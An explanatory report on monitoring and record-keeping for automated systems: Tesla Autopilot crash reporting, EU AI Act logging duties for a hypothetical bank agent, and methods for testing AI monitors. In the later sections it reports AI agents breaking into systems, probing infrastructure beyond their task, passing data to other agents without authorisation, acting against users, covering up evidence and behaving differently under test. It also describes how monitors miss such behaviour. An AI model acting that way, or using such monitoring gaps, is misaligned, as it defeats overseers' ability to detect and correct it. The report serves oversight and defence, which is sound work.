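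Tesla's comparison within its own fleet avoids this mismatch, and it is the company's best argument. Crashes missing from the data would also cancel out if the same share were missing for manual and assisted driving, but that is doubtful. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data because the car was too badly damaged. According to NHTSA, Autopilot crashes into something ahead are often severe, because neither the driver nor the system slows the car. Such impacts are the most likely to destroy the antenna that transmits the data. If 100 severe crashes happened in each mode and Tesla lost 5% of the manual ones and 20% of the assisted ones, assisted driving would appear 16% safer even though it was no safer.

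### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would count the same kind of crash on both sides, on similar roads, in similar weather, with cars of similar age and equipment. It would also check the carmaker's records against police reports and insurance claims to estimate how many crashes are missing. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, comes closer to this. It reports 79% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers, measured against a benchmark that Koopman calls much more nuanced than Tesla's.

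Matching can adjust only for recorded differences, and a driver's caution is not recorded. Tesla could avoid this problem with an experiment, since it controls the software remotely and has offered free trials of FSD. It could offer a trial to a random half of eligible owners and count every crash in both groups, whether or not FSD was on. Careful drivers, easy roads and bad weather would then be spread about evenly between the groups.

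This would need a lot of cars. At 10,000 miles a year and one major collision per 5 million miles, a group of 100,000 cars would have about 200 collisions in a year. Comparing two such groups would be enough to detect a difference of about 25% in collision rates, but not one of 10%. Tesla has more than three million cars in the US.

NHTSA could not make even a simple comparison using the crash reports it collects under its order, because the order does not require carmakers to report mileage. The senators asked the agency to change that. Senator Markey's office also objects that Tesla redacts details of its crashes from the public record. The agency says the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to rank systems.

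### The recall and the inquiry into whether it worked

Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023, covering 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla in the US with Autosteer. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), Tesla accepted that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" but did not agree with NHTSA's analysis, and said it was acting to resolve the investigation. It had found nine warranty claims that might be related, while NHTSA had listed 467 crashes. Warranty claims were a poor source of evidence because they mostly concern parts that fail, and the sensor was working as Tesla had built it.

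The remedy was a free software update with five parts, which the agency set out in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

- Drivers could choose a setting under which steering by hand cancels the cruise control as well as Autosteer, so that the car slows noticeably.
- Off the highway, the car checks attention more strictly as it approaches traffic lights and signs.
- It also checks more closely just after the driver turns Autopilot on.
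- Drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings lose Autopilot for a week.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, warnings are larger and higher on the screen.

By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That number measures delivery, not effectiveness. By the day NHTSA closed its original investigation, it had already opened another into whether the update worked, and it explained its doubts in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024).

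One reason was a set of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. The mix was almost the same as before.

| Type of crash | Before the update (467) | After the update (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit something in its path | 45% | 45% |
| Lost grip | 31% | 30% |
| Autosteer cancelled by accident | 24% | 25% |

With only 20 crashes, the match could be due to chance. The match would also appear if the update had cut all three types of crash equally, so the table cannot show whether crashes became rarer. To measure that, NHTSA needed the miles driven with and without the update, and it asked Tesla for those figures broken down by week.

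When NHTSA testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the updated and older software in when warnings began. The tougher checks therefore seem to depend on the camera, and Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* lists affected cars that have none. The setting meant to prevent accidental cancellation was off by default in cars already on the road, and NHTSA found that drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had also fixed some related problems, such as skidding on wet roads, in updates outside the recall, and the agency wanted to know why. The inquiry appears to still be open.

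### Late reports and cameras that could not see

NHTSA's order generally gives carmakers one or five days to report a crash after learning of it. In August 2025 the agency began an audit because Tesla had filed many reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025).

NHTSA's follow-up questions, in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), suggest more than one fault. They concern outages in Tesla's databases, communication parts in the cars, and data sources that had not been identifying incidents as intended, a failure that led Tesla to review its older data. The agency also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which NHTSA had read about in a newspaper. Tesla replied in November and, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), asked the agency to keep the marked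 parts of its answer private.

FSD relies on cameras alone, and the driver is supposed to compensate when they fall short. Tesla built a system that uses the cameras to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired their view, so that the car can warn the driver. A separate NHTSA investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), examined nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the system either failed to detect the problem or warned the driver only just before impact.

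Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA 212 days later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an improved detection system the next day. Either Tesla learned of the death very late, or it was slow to report it. Given this timing, an earlier report would probably have brought an earlier fix. By Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA adds that limits in how Tesla labelled its data may have led it to report too few such crashes.

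In March 2026 the agency raised this investigation to the stage that can precede a recall, and it now covers 3.2 million cars (Associated Press, *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature*, 2026). Another investigation concerns cars on FSD that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Tesla has answered such complaints by saying it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to take over (Ott, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, 2026). Many of the drivers in those accidents told regulators that the car gave no warning.

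Tesla still treats a lack of warnings as evidence of attention. *Article 39*, Tesla's collection of safety evidence for FSD, reports that drivers had received an attention warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes made by the system. Tesla takes this to demonstrate "high driver attentiveness". That inference may be sounder than it would have been in 2022, because the current monitoring is better than a steering sensor alone. But most of the drivers in the eleven crashes with emergency vehicles had also received few warnings. The 2.5% figure is weak evidence of attentiveness until someone measures how often the monitor misses a distracted driver.

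Tesla's newest vehicles have no driver to monitor. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit of how the company had certified them (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Weeks later, the agency received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed through active school zones. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the evidence was three links to videos. None of the incidents involved a crash, so no airbag went off and the reporting order did not apply.

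## The European Union's logging duty applied to AI agents

NHTSA's order requires carmakers to report certain crashes, but a company can only report what it has recorded. The EU's AI Act addresses that earlier step by requiring certain AI systems to be able to keep records. The logging duty does not apply yet, so no regulator has tested it on a real system. But its text is settled, and applying it to a single AI agent shows what the records would leave out.

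The duty covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems used in hiring, education, medicine and credit scoring, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Most of the systems in the earlier cases fall outside the duty. A coding agent or general chatbot is not high-risk just because it is capable. The Act also exempts testing before release, which would cover the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Cars are largely left to separate vehicle rules.

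### What the Act requires

The current text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, support monitoring after sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation.

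Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For every other system, including credit scoring, the Act does not specify which events are relevant.

The Act divides the work between providers and deployers, as defined in the version marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system in its work. A bank that builds an agent for its own use is both.

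The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the system-generated logs "under their control" for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. Article 19 puts a matching duty on providers, with the same minimum. Banks must keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires of them.

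Several other duties depend on these records. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Those people must be able to notice anomalies, override the output, stop the system and "remain aware" of automation bias. The last requirement is easy to meet, since a one-line warning might satisfy it and do little for someone who is approving the hundredth recommendation of the day. *How to Test for Compliance* describes ways inspectors might check such duties, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works.

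After a sale, the provider must keep collecting and analysing data on how the system performs, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, deployers "may" supply this data, and under Article 26 they are to inform the provider only "where relevant". A vendor that sells the same agent to 50 banks might therefore never receive the logs that would reveal a fault common to all of them.

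The European Commission's *Article 73* gives providers 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory refusal of credit could count. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

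These periods begin when the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so no deadline starts if nobody notices the fault. Deadlines for carmakers likewise begin when they learn of a crash.

### A later start and an unfinished standard

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The reasons it gives are late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up enforcement authorities.

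The delay covers the articles on logging, oversight and deployers. It does not cover Articles 72 and 73, which are in another chapter and have formally applied since August 2026. These two articles probably have little effect so far, because the delay also covers the rules that define which systems are high-risk.

High-risk systems on the market before the new date are also exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank that introduced an agent in November 2027 and did not change its design could avoid the logging duty indefinitely. Keeping the design unchanged would be hard, however, because vendors add tools and model companies retire old versions. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant design change.

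Two technical standards are meant to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets out common logging capabilities and a model for organising the records. The European draft, *prEN 18229-1* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), connects logging to the Act. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the European standards build on the international ones and map them to the law, so a company that follows the European standards can presume it complies. Neither draft was final in June 2026. CEN released its draft for comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, which would leave companies six months to adapt before the first deadline.

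CEN's draft requires more than the text of the Act in some respects. Under the draft, an event can be something that should have happened but did not, so a missing approval could be an entry in the log. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the company must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace it. The company must also keep reconsidering which events to record.

The draft defines traceability narrowly. The logs must let an authority or the provider verify that the system ran as the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An agent can meet both conditions and still turn a client away because it misread a document.

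### One client check at a bank

Suppose that in March 2028 a bank like the one in Srikumar and Nguyen's example uses an onboarding agent, bought from a software vendor, to check people who apply for an account with an overdraft. The agent assesses creditworthiness, so it is high-risk. An agent that only compared a passport photo with the applicant's face probably would not be. One check in this invented example goes as follows:

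1. The agent sends the application to a language model run by an outside company, and the model plans the check.
2. The agent retrieves a passport scan, a payslip and the bank's lending rules.
3. It uses tools to query a credit bureau and a sanctions list.
4. It delegates the income check to a second agent, made by another company, which answers "income not verified".
5. The model recommends refusal, and a member of the bank's staff approves it.

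The payslip came from a foreign employer, and the second agent treated it as missing because it could not read the layout. The applicant complains that the bank discriminates against foreigners, and an investigator asks for the log.

Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, list what such a log should hold: an identifier for the system, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. They call these fields mandatory, but that is an interpretation, since Article 12 prescribes fields only for biometric identification. They also expect the log to record the system's version. A log built from their list, with one line for each step, might look like the left-hand column.

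| What the minimal log contains | What the investigator would still lack |
|---|---|
| Case number, start and end times, version of the vendor's agent | The version of the outside model and the full prompt it received |
| Reference numbers of the three documents | The passages that reached the model |
| Two tool calls, both marked successful | The queries and the answers |
| A call to the second agent, and its answer | The second agent's instructions and steps, and its failure to read the payslip |
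| Recommendation to refuse, with no risk flag | Whether the income check decided the outcome |
| A staff member's ID and "approved" | What the staff member saw and whether they read it |

Every entry in the log is accurate. The investigator can see that the income check failed, but cannot tell whether the applicant had no income or the software could not read the payslip. The last entry may record an approval that someone clicked without any review, as often happens with coding agents.

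It is debatable whether this log would comply. The bank's vendor could argue that Article 12 requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and that the log shows what the system did and who approved it. The investigator could answer that the log must help people identify risks to fundamental rights, and that an unreadable payslip leading to a refusal is clearly relevant to such a risk. The investigator has the better argument, because the log gives no way to find the cause of the discrimination. But the vendor would have had to foresee this failure to log it as an event. CEN's rule on reconsidering which events to log would help once someone had complained, but recording every intermediate result would have helped earlier.

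Engineers would normally keep other records too. The AAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide to engineering for Article 12, recommends logging every call to a model, which serves all three of the Article's purposes. It also recommends tracking training runs and data versions so engineers can trace a fault to its origin. When the model belongs to someone else, neither the bank nor the vendor has those training records.

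Six months may also be too short to notice a pattern. Suppose the bank refuses 10% of applicants in general but 20% of those with foreign payslips, and that five people with foreign payslips apply each month. The bank would need about 85 of these cases, or 17 months' worth, to have an 80% chance of telling the two rates apart at the usual 5% significance level. If it keeps logs only for the six-month minimum, it will never have more than about 30, though financial services law may require it to keep them for longer.

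### Records in five places

The investigator's missing evidence may exist, but it is spread across several companies. In this example the likely holders are these:

| Company | Records it could hold | Role under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Application, documents, staff approval, final decision | Deployer |
| Software vendor | The agent's steps, the prompts it composed, tool calls | Provider |
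| Model company | Prompts and answers, exact model version, any reasoning it does not show customers | Supplier to the vendor |
| Cloud host | Server activity and network connections | Supplier to the vendor |
| Maker of the second agent | That agent's instructions, steps and errors | Supplier, or provider of a separate system |

Only the bank and the vendor clearly have a duty to keep logs of the check, and they only have to keep logs under their control. This limit is reasonable, because a bank cannot preserve data on a server it has no access to. But control depends partly on the contracts the companies write. If the bank has the right to download the vendor's logs, those logs are arguably under its control. A bank that never negotiated this right has fewer logs to keep, so buyers who are less careful with their contracts have a lighter duty.

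The Digital Omnibus partly corrects this. The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or services must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply, and member states can fine those that do not. The makers of free, open-source tools are exempt. The vendor could use this rule to demand error records from the maker of the second agent. However, the agreement has to cover only what the vendor needs to comply, so if the minimal log is enough, the suppliers can refuse to hand over more.

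Once it suspects a problem, the EU's AI Office can order a company to keep all the data needed for an investigation. This power mainly covers systems whose maker, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms. It would not cover the bank's agent in this example. An order also cannot restore records that a company has already deleted.

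Some business customers buy *zero data retention*, an arrangement under which the model company stores neither their prompts nor its answers. The model company then controls no logs of these exchanges that the Act would require it to keep. The vendor's software composes every prompt and receives every answer, so it can still save both, and the vendor or the bank would then have the only copy. If the vendor also saves nothing, the text that led to the refusal no longer exists anywhere, and the vendor would struggle to show that its system meets Article 12, which requires the system to be capable of recording events whatever its suppliers do.

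A vendor's own copy of prompts and answers still leaves out what only the model company can observe. When a routing fault at Anthropic sent some requests to the wrong servers in 2025, a customer's copy would not have shown which server had replied. A model company could solve much of this without storing customer data by returning a code with each answer that identifies the exact model version and server setup. The vendor could save that code in its log.

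The investigator might instead try to repeat the check. Article 73 bars the provider, during its investigation, from altering the system in a way that could affect later findings without first informing the authorities. This rule covers the vendor's changes to its own agent, but it does not address a model company that retires the old model on its normal schedule. Even with the same model, a second run might give a different answer.

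The surviving records are also hard to join because each company numbers its own events. Srikumar and Nguyen call for a shared format that identifies the model an agent called, the tools it used and the data it accessed. A case number that every company copied into its own log would also help and would cost almost nothing.

### Who watches the agents in practice

Even inside one company, it may be nobody's job to look at these logs. Splunk, a Cisco-owned company that sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT operations and engineering workers in ten countries. In the results, published in October 2026, 38% said their organisation had not settled who is responsible for monitoring AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 42% said their main difficulty was that a different team was responsible for it.

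In the same survey, covered in Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, 85% of respondents thought it important to see when a model invents an answer, but only 58% said they could reliably catch it. About half said their monitoring tools were not built for AI. Many of these teams also use agents to do the monitoring. Sixty-two percent often rely on them to work out why a system broke, and more than half have no way to measure whether the agents are right.

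Splunk benefits if companies believe they monitor AI poorly, and the respondents assessed themselves. The 58% is the least reliable figure, since nobody checked whether these people catch invented answers, and a team that misses them would not know. The ownership figure is more reliable because people usually know whether monitoring is part of their job, though an engineer might be unaware of a decision made in the compliance department. Neither news report gives the number of respondents who work at banks or with high-risk systems. The survey is therefore evidence that confusion about responsibility is common, but not of how many companies would fail to meet the Act.

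The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a similar weakness among mid-sized companies. Most have record-retention policies, but they often cannot prove that a policy covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. The IAPP also warns that an organisation chart does not demonstrate oversight. A company must be able to name the reviewer, the decisions they may take, and what should prompt them to step in. This is an adviser's judgement, not a measurement, but an inspector could easily check it by asking the bank to produce the log of one named case by the end of the day.

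Driouich and colleagues' results suggest that inspectors will find some parts of the duty much easier to check than others. Their software looks for gaps in companies' answers to compliance questionnaires. It was right every time about whether logs were kept long enough, because that only requires comparing the retention period with the six-month minimum. But the test covered only 41 answers about nine AI systems, and because the software reads questionnaires, it cannot check whether the logs contain what a company claims.

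### Cost, privacy and the case for fuller logs

Storing the text alone should not make full logs too expensive, which is Srikumar and Nguyen's objection to them. Suppose each check produces 200,000 tokens of prompts, answers and tool results, or about 0.8 megabytes, and the bank checks 1,000 people a day. Six months of records would take up about 146 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. An agent usually sends the model everything so far with each new call, so if it makes 50 calls per check and the software saves the whole text each time, the total rises to about 3.7 terabytes. Saving only what is new at each call avoids this.

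Most of the expense comes from making the records searchable, securing them and running monitors over them, and AI monitors also need computing power. In Splunk's survey, 57% of organisations spent more on monitoring than on the infrastructure being monitored, and half had received an unexpectedly large monitoring bill that year. Splunk sells this kind of product, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the bills. But the figures cover all monitoring of computer systems, not just AI, and a bank could keep full records in cheap storage and search them only after a complaint.

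Srikumar and Nguyen recommend two ways to limit monitoring that cybersecurity teams already use. One is to monitor the riskiest uses most closely, which fits the bank, since refusing credit matters more than summarizing a meeting. The other is sampling, for example logging one network packet in every 1,000. Sampling works for studying traffic, but an applicant who contests a refusal needs the record of that refusal, which would almost certainly be missing if the bank logged only one case in 1,000. Driouich and colleagues also count logging only a sample as a compliance gap.

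Privacy is a stronger reason than cost to limit the logs. A full record of the check would contain the applicant's passport details, salary and debts, as well as anything the model speculated about them, and engineers at several companies might be able to open it. The log doesn't need its own copy of the payslip, because the bank already holds one. It can store a reference and a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Personal details are harder to remove from prompts, where they are mixed with instructions that an investigator needs.

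EU data protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. It also lets them process data to meet a legal obligation, which gives the bank a firm basis for the logs the Act requires, but any further logging needs another justification. Article 12 does not say what a credit-scoring log must contain, so a cautious lawyer may advise the bank to record little, because a minimal log is easier to defend under data protection law. A final standard with a clear list of events to record would make fuller logs legally safer.

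Some of applicants' privacy interests favour detailed logs. The bank must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, but someone who wants to contest a decision also needs evidence of how the bank reached it. A record of the failed income check would protect the applicant with the foreign payslip better than no record.

One extra log entry, recording that the second agent could not read a document, would have explained the refusal while revealing almost nothing personal. But the log would have included that entry only if someone had anticipated the failure, whereas a full record would have captured it anyway. The bank could therefore keep the full text of each check for a limited time, with access only for investigating complaints, and keep the short entries for as long as it takes to notice a pattern.

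## How monitoring gaps can be found before an incident

The bank in the last example would learn that its log was missing an entry only after an applicant complained. It could have found out earlier by testing its monitoring, but it would have had little official guidance on how to do so. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems after release, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the workshop results with a review of 87 papers, and lists unsolved problems rather than giving instructions. Workshop participants said they had no trusted standards for monitoring methods and nothing to check the monitoring itself against.

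Five methods can each find some of the gaps.

### Comparing two counts

To find out how much of its agents' work reaches the monitor, a company needs a count that does not come from the monitor. Billing and compute records are good candidates because the company keeps them for other reasons. *Reconciliation* means comparing the two counts. The company picks a period, adds up the tokens its models processed, adds up the tokens the monitor received, and breaks down the difference by workload. In this invented example, a company's agents use 40 billion tokens in a day:

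| Workload | Billed (billion tokens) | Received by the monitor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's coding agents | 24 | 23.8 | 99% |
| RL training | 12 | 11.9 | 99% |
| Evaluation runs | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| **Total** | **40** | **35.7** | **89%** |

The monitor loses almost nothing from two workloads and never runs on the third, but the total alone doesn't show that the losses are so uneven.

Totals can also agree by accident. If the software sends 5% of transcripts to the monitor twice and drops another 5%, the two counts match. Comparing individual records avoids this, but only if every system stores the same identifier for the same piece of work. Rao and colleagues list logs scattered across many machines as a barrier to monitoring. Small differences between the totals are normal, since a task that runs past midnight may be counted on different days in the two systems.

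Reconciliation can't find activity that is missing from both counts. One workshop participant said they didn't know which AI systems employees were using on their personal devices, and that use would not appear on the company's bill either. Reconciliation also doesn't show whether the monitor correctly interpreted what it received.

OpenAI would have learned little from it about the hacking tests of July 2026, because the company had chosen not to monitor them. It would have been more useful for RL training, where dated counts would show how far OpenAI's account of its earlier monitoring conflicts with what METR found on 21 July. It could also have narrowed the outside estimate, reported by CNA, that 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more capable internal agents was eligible for monitoring.

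The agents also must not be able to alter the independent count. In a post on 6 October 2026, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record AI activity as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Billing records are safer than transcripts if agents cannot write to the billing records.

### Planting harmless events

Reconciliation can show that a record arrived. To find out whether anyone would notice a problem in it, staff can run a *seeded test*. They create harmless events that resemble real problems, such as an agent deleting a dummy backup or trying to use a fake password, and keep a private list of what they planted and when. The events pass through the ordinary systems, and staff then count how many the log captured, the monitor flagged, a reviewer opened and someone acted on. The time each step took gives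 the detection delay.

A company that feeds test transcripts straight into its monitor learns only about the monitor. For example, when Anthropic ran tests with dangerous commands in Claude Code, it tested the person or classifier making the decision, but not the stages before that decision.

Suppose the whole chain catches all *n* planted events. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that fits the result at 95% confidence, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 30 tests without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 10%, and 300 with up to 1%. A single miss among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

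This limit applies only to events like the ones planted. Three hundred copies of one deletion amount to little more than a single test, since a monitor that recognises one copy will probably recognise the rest. If the 300 consist of ten kinds of event with 30 examples each, the company can claim a limit of about 1% for the mixture but only about 10% for any one kind. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that the results of AI model evaluations mean much outside the settings tested. Tests that try to provoke a real model into misbehaving can also mislead because, as Rao and colleagues note, some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do.

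A small test can expose a bad system, but it takes many more events to show that a system is good. In cybersecurity, where simulated attacks are common, the vendor Picus Security ran more than 160 million of them on live systems and reported that organisations detect only one in seven, according to Help Net Security's *A hollowed out data layer is making CISOs fly blind*. A security vendor has an interest in alarming figures, but a company with a true detection rate anywhere near one in seven would find out from 20 planted events.

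OpenAI is adding this kind of test to its research systems. Its technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work, and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. Seeded tests take up reviewers' time, and a responder might shut down a real service because of a fake alarm, so someone on duty needs to know about the test.

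### Replaying past incidents

A company can run its monitor on the stored records of a real incident, as OpenAI did for the Hugging Face break-in and for its long-running agents. The testers feed in the records in their original order, with the same alert settings that staff use, and note when the first alert would have gone out. They should also run the monitor on ordinary records from the same weeks to count false alarms. Unlike a planted event, a real incident may contain behaviour that no test designer would have thought of.

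A replay uses existing logs, so it cannot reveal what they missed. It also cannot show what a person would have done with the alert.

The main danger in replaying a known incident is tuning the monitor to that incident. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a monitor's instructions, each with only a 10% chance of catching an incident of this type. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one version catches the known incident is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The team keeps that version and reports a successful replay, but its chance of catching the next incident of this type is still 10%.

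Developers can look for gaps by fixing a monitor's settings before opening the test records and using incidents that its builders have not studied. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR's work with four AI companies in early 2026 documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. If the companies shared the records, each could test its monitor on the others' incidents. A monitor that caught all 44 could still have a miss rate as high as about 7% (3/44, the approximate 95% upper bound), and that bound would apply only to the kinds of incident that people notice.

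Companies can also search old records without starting from a particular incident. After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from one of the training runs that had contributed to the model behind most of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the model probed infrastructure outside its task more often as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents were not meant to have, rose sharply. A monitor running during training could have shown this months earlier if someone had counted the serious cases separately.

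### Estimating what nobody found

None of the three methods shows how many real problems went unnoticed. Rao and colleagues describe this as a general barrier, because reliable labels showing which outputs were wrong are often late, expensive or unavailable after release. A company can still estimate the number of missed problems if it has two detectors that work independently. Ecologists use the same technique to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking the fish from one catch and seeing how many of them turn up in a second.

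Suppose a monitor finds 40 real problems in a month. Staff, who have not seen the monitor's flags, report 10 problems, 8 of which the monitor also found. The monitor therefore caught 80% of the problems staff reported. If it caught the same share of all problems, there were 40 / 0.8 = 50 in total. The monitor and staff together found 42 (40 + 10 − 8), so about 8 remain undetected.

With so few staff reports, the estimate is rough. A monitor that catches 8 of 10 reported cases could have a true recall from about 44% to 97%, which would put the total between 42 and about 90. The company also needs to check that the flags are correct. If 10 of the monitor's 40 flags were false positives, and staff had reported none of those 10, the estimate would fall to about 38.

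A bigger error occurs when both detectors catch the same obvious cases. In the next table, the monitor and staff report the same numbers as before, but there are actually 100 problems.

| | Conspicuous problems | Subtle problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually occurred | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Found by the monitor | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Reported by staff | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Found by both | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Estimated total | 40 | None possible | 50 |

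The estimate of 50 is right for the conspicuous problems, but there are 100 problems in all, so 58 are unseen instead of 8. If there had been 600 subtle problems and the monitor had still found 8 of them, the estimate would still be 50. When the monitor catches every problem that employees flag, as OpenAI reported for its monitor, the formula always gives a total equal to the monitor's count.

The estimate can also be too high, because the overlap will be small if staff mostly notice bad writing and the monitor mostly notices deleted files. A company can reduce both errors by estimating each type of problem separately, though this doesn't work for a type that one of the detectors never finds.

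Two AI monitors built on similar models make a poor pair. The AI models that METR used to read the Hugging Face transcripts resembled those that carried out the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the analysis was often swayed by the agents' own reasoning and called it "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. A monitor that reads reasoning is better paired with one that looks only at effects, such as changed files or network connections. User feedback can also help detect problems, although a participant in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy.

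### Retesting when something changes

The results of all these methods go out of date as companies change their models, tools and logs. The people making a change often don't know which monitors rely on what they are changing.

Security teams usually pay for log storage by volume, and many have stopped collecting some logs to cut costs. According to an opinion piece in Help Net Security, these teams rarely know which of their detection rules have stopped working as a result, because the logs are cut in one system and the rules run in another. The vendor Picus attributes half of all detection rule failures to gaps in log collection. Whatever the exact share, a rule that looks for an event in a log will stop firing if nobody collects that log, and it will not produce an error.

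The article proposes listing the log sources and fields that each detection rule needs. Before anyone removes a source, software checks the list and reports any rule that would stop working. For AI agents, the list would also have to include the model's version, its tool names and the format of its written reasoning. After each change, the company reruns a fixed set of planted events and stored records and compares the results with the earlier ones.

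The number of test events a company needs depends on the kind of failure. If a log source disappears, every event that depends on it goes unnoticed, so one planted event per source will reveal the loss. A gradual decline is much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a monitor's recall has fallen from 90% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 200 fresh events before the change and 200 after it.

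The list of changes can also be incomplete. In August 2025, Anthropic changed how it spread traffic across its servers, which nobody would have thought of as a change to Claude's quality. Some changes happen outside the company, and participants in the NIST workshops described struggling to keep up with new features that vendors add to existing products. Planting one test event per log source every day, whether or not anything is known to have changed, covers some of the changes the list leaves out.

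### Who should run the checks

Most of this work has to happen inside the company, because it is continuous and needs access to billing records, live systems and private transcripts. The team that built a monitor should not be the only one to test it, since they will tend to plant test events they already had in mind when they designed it. Outsiders also have reason to doubt a company's own results. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures.

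Outside checks have begun. A METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and the results were published in March 2026. METR and Redwood Research carried out a similar exercise at OpenAI that summer. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. METR's search could serve as the second detector that the overlap estimate needs. However, METR will also have the monitor's records for that run, so it would have to finish its own search before looking at them for the two lists to be independent.

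Outsiders work on terms that the companies largely control:

- After the exercise at OpenAI, the company received a 61-page report and the public a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed, according to The Straits Times.
- METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that any company could have left the assessment silently before approving the use of its private information. METR also sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, partly to preserve its working relationships.
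- Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's four assessors, may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Silent exit is the most damaging of these for readers who want to compare companies. If companies with poor results can leave unnoticed, the published results will make the industry look better than it is. Apollo's terms are better, since readers at least learn where evidence is missing. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access for evaluators that Sam Altman promised in September.

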